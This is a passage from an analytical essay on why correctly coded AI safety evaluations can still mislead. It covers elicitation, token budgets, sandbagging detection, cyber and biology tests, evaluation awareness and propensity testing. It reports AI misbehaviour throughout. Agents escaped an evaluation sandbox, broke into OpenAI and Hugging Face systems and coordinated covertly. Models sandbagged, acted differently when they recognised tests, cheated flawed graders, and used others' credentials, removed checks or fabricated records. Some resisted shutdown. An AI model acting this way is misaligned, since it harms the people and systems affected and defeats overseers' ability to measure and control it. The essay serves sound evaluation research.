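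The critic is right that adding a sentence to the specification can change a fault's category, which is a good reason to write fuller specifications. Once the sentence about replies exists, any reviewer can check it against the log without an opinion about what makes good customer service. A short specification should therefore not count in a developer's favour, even though a harness is less likely to depart from it. A general statement can also be enough to expose an error. No document specified when Chen's harness could read the database, but under τ-bench's published rule the scorer compares the agent's final database with the correct one, and the harness had stopped doing that.

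But other sentences would not help in this way. Suppose the specification said, "An agent that passes will also follow the airline's rules with real customers." If this were false, the critic could again call the error a departure from the specification, but the reviewer could not find it by comparing the code, the documents and the logs. She would have to watch agents deal with real customers, just as she would if the sentence had never been written. Similarly, METR could write any of its three ways of counting into a specification and follow it exactly, but that would not make the resulting number the model's true time horizon.

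The errors therefore still differ in the evidence needed to find them. A reviewer can find some by comparing the parts of a test with each other, but others only by comparing the test with something outside it. OpenAI could repair the `get_annotation` problem by adding the name to the description, and a reviewer could confirm the repair in minutes. She would still not know whether a model that fixes bugs in a dozen public Python projects could do the same in a company's private code.

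## Correct code and wrong conclusions about capability

Suppose the harness for the 4-of-40 test is flawless. To conclude from the low score that the model lacks the dangerous capability, the developer still needs four premises:

1. The test drew out the best performance that an attacker could get from the model.
2. The model was trying to succeed.
3. The tasks cover the ways in which the model could help someone do harm.
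4. The threshold marks the point at which the model would cause real harm.

If one of these is false, the model may still be harmless, but the low score is no longer good evidence that it is. Mistakes about the tasks or the threshold can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

### Whether the test drew out the model's best

Some of the clearest evidence on elicitation comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that doesn't test dangerous capabilities. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In September 2026 the benchmark's developer, ARC Prize, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives results for the same model on two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.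 The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, published on the same day, were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the other. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness could have raised the effort from low to maximum, gained 45 points and reasonably believed that 62.7% was the model's best. But Astra did much better than that on the other harness even with its reasoning turned off. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

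Neither harness was faulty. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to a claim about what an attacker could do, because an attacker would use whatever features were available.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings changed. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores,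 but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed the same pattern.

A change of harness can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

Much of the recent evidence from tests of dangerous capabilities concerns the model's budget, which evaluators usually measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks their hacking skills over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do, but without it the newest models succeed so often that the institute can no longer calculate a trend. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest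 tasks on every attempt within the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

A fixed token limit affects the longest tasks first, and these often most resemble real attacks. AISI found that no model could complete its 32-step simulated attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have correctly reported that every model failed, but that result would not show whether any model could succeed with a larger budget.

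McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the point at which extra tokens stop helping. They used AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Their measure of how fast the score was still rising is:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

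This gives the number of percentage points a model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if the curve kept its slope. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as nearly flat if that gain was less than 1 point. All ten models were still above this threshold at 50 million tokens, and three of the five models they examined on the 32-step attack were still above it at 100 million.

The cut-off is low, however. A model would pass it with two extra successes in its 355 attempts between 25 million and 50 million tokens. The share of tasks that need a large budget gives a better idea of the effect. The Decoder reports that about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. In a set of 40, that would be about three tasks, too few to raise a model's score from 4 to the threshold of 20, but they could easily raise a score of 18 to the threshold.

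A larger token budget does not always help. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, models gained almost nothing from going far beyond the usual 16,000 tokens. But small gains may also mean that the harness gives the model no good way to use the extra tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, letting models resubmit answers added 9.3 points when they got no feedback and 25.2 when the harness reported whether each answer was correct. Attackers often get this kind of feedback, because they can see whether they have broken in.

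McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small for its successor, even with the same harness.

Testing cannot establish the first premise for every possible attacker, because someone could always find a better prompt or spend more money, but the safety claim can be about a particular attacker. A developer worried about a lone amateur with $1,000 can test the model with the tools and tokens that $1,000 would buy, plus a margin. A claim about a government with a large budget would need much more testing. In either case, a curve of scores against budget gives the regulator more information than a single score.

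The EU's AI Code of Practice similarly requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" and to match them to what potential misusers could do. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared what eight developers reported about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described measures such as repeated attempts, extra tools and versions of the model that do not refuse. The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are "Not Mentioned".

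### Whether the model was trying

Better tools and a larger budget make no difference if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has found that models can sometimes sandbag when told to. A dishonest developer could train a model to sandbag, and the behavior could also arise by accident, for instance if training meant to remove a dangerous skill only hid it. There is less evidence of models choosing to underperform on their own, and it comes from scenarios that researchers constructed for the purpose.

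The best test of whether evaluators would notice a model underperforming is an exercise by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team tried to identify which. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three models that performed normally. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

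However, when the second team trained the models on a single correct example of the task, the underperforming models returned to their full scores. Some honest models also improved, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This is less of a problem for an inability argument, because the regulator mainly needs to know what the model can do, and a developer could report the score after this training.

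Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that underperform without being trained to. All their examples came from one base model, and the tests had clear right answers. The exercise included few models and only one team of investigators, so it can't provide a general detection rate. Training also requires a correct solution, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

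Clinical psychologists have a simpler way to catch people who fake memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing should score at about the level of chance, so a person who scores far lower must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this method on small language models. It did not work, because models told to underperform tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. The method would not work on the 40 capture-the-flag tasks either, because random guessing almost never finds a flag, so no score can fall below chance.

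In the hypothetical report, the developer has no evidence about how hard the model tried. Reading the log would reveal an open refusal, but Taylor and colleagues found that transcripts did not reliably reveal hidden underperformance. The developer should state the second premise as an assumption and describe how it tested that assumption.

### Isolated tasks and simulated attacks

Even if a model performs as well as it can on every task, the evaluation may have used the wrong tasks. To test more than isolated skills, AISI built "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulation that starts with reconnaissance and ends with control of a company's entire network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

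AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. The model finished the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

It would be hard to predict either result from the other. If the model had a 73% chance of completing each of the 32 steps, independently and without retries, it would finish the whole attack about once in 24,000 attempts. To finish 3 times in 10, it would need a success rate of about 96% per step. In practice, many steps are easier than an expert task, and the model can try again after a mistake. A developer with only the results of isolated tasks has no good way to estimate these effects, and could make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

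Simulation results can also mislead. AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", tests attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so it never showed what it could do in the industrial part. A developer might have wrongly concluded that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A safety submission based on the earlier version would have become outdated even though no new model had been released.

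These simulations also lack active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms, both of which make real attacks harder. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but it can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A high score could therefore overstate the danger to a bank with a good security team. AISI plans to add defenders and monitoring.

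### What the Hugging Face incident revealed about cyber tests

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked real systems, breaking into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The isolation failure concerns the software claim, while the break-ins are evidence about the agents' capability. The agents' behavior in these break-ins differed greatly from what their test results might have suggested.

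The evaluation, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. A developer who argued from those 198 failures that its models could not break into a real company would have been wrong, and the agents that were stuck on these tasks helped to show why. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on their shared message board, 93% came from this unsolved group.

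The failures were poor evidence of what the agents could do. OpenAI says that some of the tasks may have no known solution, in which case failing them shows nothing about the model. The test was also meant to measure agents working separately, but they found a way to communicate and shared what they had learned. A test that scores each agent alone can't show what hundreds of them could do together. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

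The break-in did not improve the agents' scores either, so someone who looked only at the scores would have missed the most serious demonstration of capability in the exercise.

Small (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement in its technical report that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". This partly answers the question that AISI's undefended simulations leave open. But "hardened" is OpenAI's description, and OpenAI ran some of the systems that the agents broke into. The incident refutes the claim that such agents can't break into a real company, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed. The agents used a very large amount of computing power and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and nobody knows how they would have done against a hundred other companies.

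### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, the best evidence suggests that tests made language models look more dangerous than they were. Models have outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. A regulator might infer from these results that a beginner with such a model could do an expert's work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged the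 results did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers had chosen the language models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, and ran them without the usual safety filters.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the language model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference is suggestive but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

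The gap between the benchmarks and the laboratory has good explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Some of the work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

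The participants may also not have got the best out of the models, which would make this partly a failure of elicitation. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the language model group never uploaded an image. However, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

The trial could have missed a moderate effect because so few people finished the core tasks that it had little statistical power, or chance of detecting a real difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that if language models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have detected the difference only 36% of the time. If the models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, it would have detected the difference 73% of the time. The finding of "no significant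 difference" is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

The researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that language models make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a small reduction in success to more than a doubling, although the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. People with language models also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

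The models are a bigger limitation. Most of them date from mid-2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, people and tasks. Hong and colleagues say their trial may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. It doesn't show what a 2026 model could do for a beginner, or what the 2025 models could do for someone with a biology degree. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain the materials, so the completion rates could be too high for a lone amateur.

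### Whether the threshold corresponds to harm

Even if a larger trial with current models found that they make beginners exactly 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the regulator would still have to decide whether this was dangerous. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much extra success for novices would be meaningful. A factor of 1.4 could matter a great deal if one beginner in ten would succeed without help, but it hardly matters if only one in a million would. The danger also depends on how many people would try and how much damage each success would do, and no benchmark measures either.

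The threshold of 20 in the hypothetical cyber test has the same weakness, because it came from apprentices who could use only a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the comparison group has AI assistance. Suppose apprentices who use models already on the market solve 30 of the tasks. A regulator who wants to know whether the new model could bring an amateur up to the level of an apprentice with only a search engine should keep the threshold at 20. But if the regulator wants to know what the new model would add to the tools attackers already have, it would need to be compared with those tools, and a score of 25 might then not be alarming.

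## Correct code and wrong conclusions about propensity

Some models can already break into networks. Their developers can't argue that the models lack the skill, so they have to rely on controls or argue that the models won't misuse their abilities. Suppose one such developer runs the server maintenance test 40 times, with another user's password stored in a file on the machine. The harness works perfectly, and the model finishes every job without using the password. The developer concludes that the model won't use other people's passwords when working for customers.

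| What the developer has to assume | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The test resembles real use. | The test job takes ten minutes, while real jobs last for hours and involve hundreds of files. |
| The model doesn't act differently because it recognises a test. | The model leaves the password alone because it suspects that someone planted it. |
| The tests include the situations that matter. | The model takes the password only when it can't finish the job otherwise, and this never happens in the test. |
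| The scored behaviour expresses the tendency in the claim. | The instructions told the model to stay out of other users' files, so the test measured obedience. |

These assumptions fail more easily than those behind a capability claim. Even an artificial test can reveal a capability, but any difference between the test and ordinary use could make a propensity claim wrong. In a capability test, the developer can also allow for error by giving the model more help than an attacker would have. In a propensity test, the developer could similarly try to make misbehaviour more tempting than it is in real use, but would have to show that it was in fact more tempting.

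### Questionnaires and agents

The easiest propensity tests to run ask a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise this approach in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. One of their examples, from the trustworthiness benchmark TrustLLM, casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe.

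To get from such answers to a claim about agents, an evaluator has to assume that the answers predict what the model does inside an agent loop. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give four reasons for doubt:

- **Inputs:** A questionnaire describes the situation in a few sentences and usually points out the moral issue. An agent has to work out the situation from emails, files and chat messages.
- **Outputs:** The questionnaire usually offers a few fixed options. An agent builds its own plan from small steps, each of which may look harmless.
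- **Interaction:** The questionnaire usually ends after one answer, while an agent sees the results of its actions and adapts.
- **Internal processing:** The agent loop adds memory and planning, which can change what the model decides.

A questionnaire version of the password test might include the question, "You find a colleague's password. Do you use it?" Almost any model would give the right answer. An agent might find the same password on the thirtieth step of a repair, with nothing to indicate that using it is an ethical question.

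Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests as agents. They also cite one in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They describe the evidence as preliminary, and some of it concerns capability rather than propensity. For instance, the finding that tools make models more accurate shows that agents perform differently, but not that they behave worse. They also accept that a well-designed questionnaire could be valid for narrow risks that arise only in chat.

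The maintenance test avoids most of these objections because the model actually does the job. But it covers only one kind of job, and the model may detect that the test is artificial.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models transcripts drawn from 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked whether each was a test or real use. Its main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

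Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly. Unprompted mentions of being tested give a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during training.

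A regulator can't tell from either limit whether recognition changes what the model does. Anthropic comes closer to showing this in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell from the 43% figure whether the model behaves better or worse with customers.

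Two experiments from November 2026 found effects in opposite directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work on one task, and few real tests include such an explicit label.

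peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a set of similar traps, where it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task whose grader happened to have a flaw, Fable 5.2 cheated too. peralice's impression was that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often. If so, a developer who compared them only on the traps would have thought Fable 5.2 much more honest than it was.

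OpenAI's evidence suggests that tests can also make models look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respect warnings. They compared results on a test with similar cases from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real attempts.

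The models' success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. In the second case, they may have taken the warning itself for a trick. However, a confusing scenario could cause both the wrong guess and the failure. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

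Other researchers have found little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high rate of recognition therefore doesn't by itself show that a test result is wrong, but the developer has to check, and some evaluators have decided that they can't check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

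### The evaluation differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose measuring the gap directly:

evaluation differential = rate in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like real use

In the worked example, a model schemes (covertly works against its instructions) in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence indicates that recognising the test lowers the scheming rate by 20 percentage points. The differential, which is the test rate minus the rate in use, is then −20 points, so the rate in use is 5 − (−20), or 25%. The model passes the test even though its rate in use is above the claimed 10% limit.

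Repeating the test doesn't reveal this gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models and a benchmark in which half the contexts are test-like and half resemble real use. The first model behaves well in every test-like context and in none of the others. The second behaves well half the time in both kinds of context. Both models average 50% no matter how many runs the evaluator adds, although the differential is 100 points for the first and zero for the second. Reporting the two halves separately would reveal the difference, but that is impossible if the benchmark contains only test-like contexts.

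The consequences depend on what the developer claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims by whether they survive, which would work as follows for the password test:

| Claim | What survives |
|---|---|
| "The model used the password at least once in this test." | The claim survives for the conditions of the test, but gives no rate for real use. |
| "The model uses the password no more often in real use than in the test." | The claim survives if evidence shows that the test makes misuse more likely. |
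| "The model uses the password in 2% of real jobs." | The claim becomes weaker. If the direction of the gap is known, the test gives an upper or lower limit. |
| "The model uses the password in fewer than 1% of real jobs." | The developer has to withdraw the claim if the gap puts the real rate above 1%. |
| Any claim for which nobody can estimate the gap | The claim is undetermined, and the regulator should treat it as weakened. |

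The first claim is the easiest to support, but it is evidence of danger. The second is the only reassuring claim that holds without an estimate of the gap's size, though the developer must still know the gap's direction.

Vishwarupe and colleagues apply this scheme to work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Training against scheming reduced covert behaviour in tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test and fell when they introduced such reasoning, so at least part of the improvement depended on awareness. The experiment doesn't measure the rate of covert behaviour in real use, which differs from a test in many other ways.

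Vishwarupe and colleagues worked only from public reports and have not yet measured a differential themselves. Their method requires someone to specify what real use looks like. A developer deciding this alone could choose conditions in which its model behaves well, so they want independent auditors to be able to challenge the choice.

### How many clean runs a rare behaviour needs

Even if the model acts exactly as it would in real use, a small test can miss a rare behaviour. Let p be the true rate of misuse. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misuse in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

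(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For the 40 clean runs, this gives 7.5%, slightly above the exact figure of about 7% given earlier. The developer would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, and 30,000 to lower it to 1 in 10,000. Even at 1 in 10,000, a company that gave the model a million jobs could see 100 misuses.

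Counting runs can also overstate precision. Suppose the developer writes ten scenarios and runs each one 30 times. The formula gives an upper bound of 1% for 300 runs. But if the scenario almost entirely determines what the model does, the developer effectively has only ten independent observations. The exact upper bound for ten observations is about 26%, even if the scenarios are a random sample of real jobs.

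The bound also holds only for the conditions the developer sampled. Suppose the model takes the password exactly when it can't finish the job otherwise, and this happens in 1 real job in 200. The true rate of misuse is then 5,000 in a million jobs. If the model can finish every test job without the password, a million test runs will show no misuse, and the formula will correctly give a bound of 3 in a million. The developer would be wrong to apply that bound to real jobs, because some of them can't be finished without the password.

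### Role-play and obedience

The last assumption concerns what the behaviour means. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. It reviews 19 influential studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how the model's work is scored).

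Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to score. Three of the authors scored each pair on construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the findings apply outside the experiment), using the framework by Salaudeen and colleagues. To be rated "reasonable" on construct validity, a study had to define the property precisely, distinguish it from similar ones, and address other explanations such as memorisation or obedience to the prompt. "Caution" meant notable concerns, and "insufficient" meant concerns serious enough to undermine the result.

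| Kind of validity | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External | 0 | 24 | 1 |

The seven "reasonable" scores for construct validity came from seven different studies. Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that the evidence points towards the risk but has significant flaws, not that the risk is small.

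In a study of how models respond to threats of shutdown, some models took harmful actions to avoid it, which could express a tendency towards self-preservation. But the scenario left a harmful action as the only way to achieve the model's goal, and some models justified their choice by its value to the organisation. They may have been solving the problem they were given or acting out a story. Uuk and colleagues rated the study "caution" as evidence of self-preservation but "reasonable" as evidence of agency, because the transcripts were better evidence that the models could plan and act on their own.

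A similar mistake can make a model look safe. If the prompt in the password test forbids opening other users' files, a clean result shows that the model follows an explicit rule. It does not show what the model would do without that rule, and many real customers will not think to write one.

The review mostly covers capabilities, because there are few good studies of propensities, so its results can't be read as a pass rate for propensity tests. It also includes only studies published up to August 2025. The scores are subjective too. All three raters agreed on 60% of them, and one standard measure of agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance. That measure tends to be low when most scores fall in one category, as they did here, and another that allows for this gave 0.67.

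Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible", partly because models may recognise public benchmarks from memory. This is a fair objection to the claim that models understand themselves. But evaluation awareness could still affect the password test, because a model that recognises the test from memory could change its behaviour just as easily as one that works out that it is being tested.

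### What other evidence adds

A developer can respond by making the test more realistic, for example by filling the server with ordinary files, making the job last for hours and including some jobs that the model can't finish with its own permissions. This would support the assumptions about resemblance and coverage, and make the scenario harder to recognise as a test. But these changes may work less well on later models. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and suspiciously convenient obstacles.

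Another approach is to build tests from real use. OpenAI researchers have taken real conversations, removed the model's last reply and had a new model write its own. These tests sample the tasks people actually bring to models, including ones a test designer would not think of. They are less suitable for agents, because the developer usually has to simulate the tools, and a mistake in the simulation can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by some model families look more test-like than others, and that this difference remained even after the model under test had rewritten the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the model's own family, although a new model has no conversations of its own.

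Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test, even when its output doesn't mention this. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic method that found such signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified and 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Researchers can also change these internal states and see whether behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted in a test as it did with users. This is direct evidence about the second assumption, but the model had been trained to have the problem. An outside evaluator would also need access to the model's internals, which developers rarely give.

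Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking the test on models that researchers have trained to misbehave, the nearest equivalent to the drug laboratory's reference standard. If the password test failed to catch a model known to steal passwords, its clean result for the new model would mean little. If the test caught that model, this would show that it can detect the tendency, but not that it would catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

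OpenAI also uses AI agents with large computing budgets to search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Such a search can disprove the claim that a model never does something, but it can't show how often the model does it in ordinary use, because it looks for the worst cases.

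Only monitoring after release observes the behaviour the developer's claim is about. It can estimate how often the model uses someone else's password in real jobs, if the monitor detects this, and it can uncover situations that no tester imagined. It comes too late to support the decision to release the model, although a developer could start with a small group of customers and expand as evidence accumulates. Uuk and colleagues add that monitoring is not enough for the most severe kinds of loss of control, because people might not detect the incident or be able to recover from it.

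## How much confidence verified code can add

Code and measures can both fail, so a regulator who reads that a harness has passed its checks needs to know how much this should change her mind. A small Bayesian calculation gives a rough answer. It starts with a prior, the probability that the AI model is dangerous before the test, and revises it after the result. The inputs are illustrative, so the results show how the software claim and the measurement claim interact but are not estimates for any real AI model.

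### The calculation

Let c be the probability that the harness's code is correct. Let v be the probability that the specified test is valid, which here means good enough to tell a dangerous AI model from a safe one. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold is:

q = c × v

When both conditions hold, a dangerous AI model scores below the threshold 5% of the time and a safe one does so 95% of the time. When either fails, dangerous and safe models both score below the threshold 90% of the time, so the score gives no information about which kind a model is. The 90% figure is high because crashes, early cut-offs and similar faults mostly lower scores. Before the test, the regulator puts the probability of danger at 30%.

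The chances of a low score are then:

P(low score, if dangerous) = 0.05q + 0.90(1 − q) = 0.90 − 0.85q

P(low score, if safe) = 0.95q + 0.90(1 − q) = 0.90 + 0.05q

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of danger after a low score:

P(dangerous, after a low score) = 0.30(0.90 − 0.85q) ÷ [0.30(0.90 − 0.85q) + 0.70(0.90 + 0.05q)]

which simplifies to:

P(dangerous, after a low score) = (0.27 − 0.255q) ÷ (0.90 − 0.22q)

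Suppose c is 0.8 and v is 0.6, so q is 0.48. Out of 1,000 AI models, 300 are dangerous, and about 148 of those score low. Of the 700 safe ones, about 647 score low. The regulator sees about 794 low scores, and 18.6% of them belong to dangerous models.

| Situation | c | v | Dangerous AI models that score low | Probability of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.6 | 49% | 18.6% |
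| Code certainly correct | 1 | 0.6 | 39% | 15.2% |
| Test certainly valid | 0.8 | 1 | 22% | 9.1% |
| Both certain | 1 | 1 | 5% | 2.2% |

Perfect verification of the code lowers the probability of danger by 3.4 percentage points. Certainty that the test is valid lowers it by 9.5 points, and both together lower it by 16.4. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects because a low score is informative only when the code is correct and the test is valid.

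A regulator with a different prior would get different percentages, but perfecting the code would still multiply the odds of danger by 0.79 and perfecting the test would multiply them by 0.44.

### The limit that validity sets

With perfect code, c is 1 and q equals v. The lowest probability of danger that code checks can achieve is therefore:

(0.27 − 0.255v) ÷ (0.90 − 0.22v)

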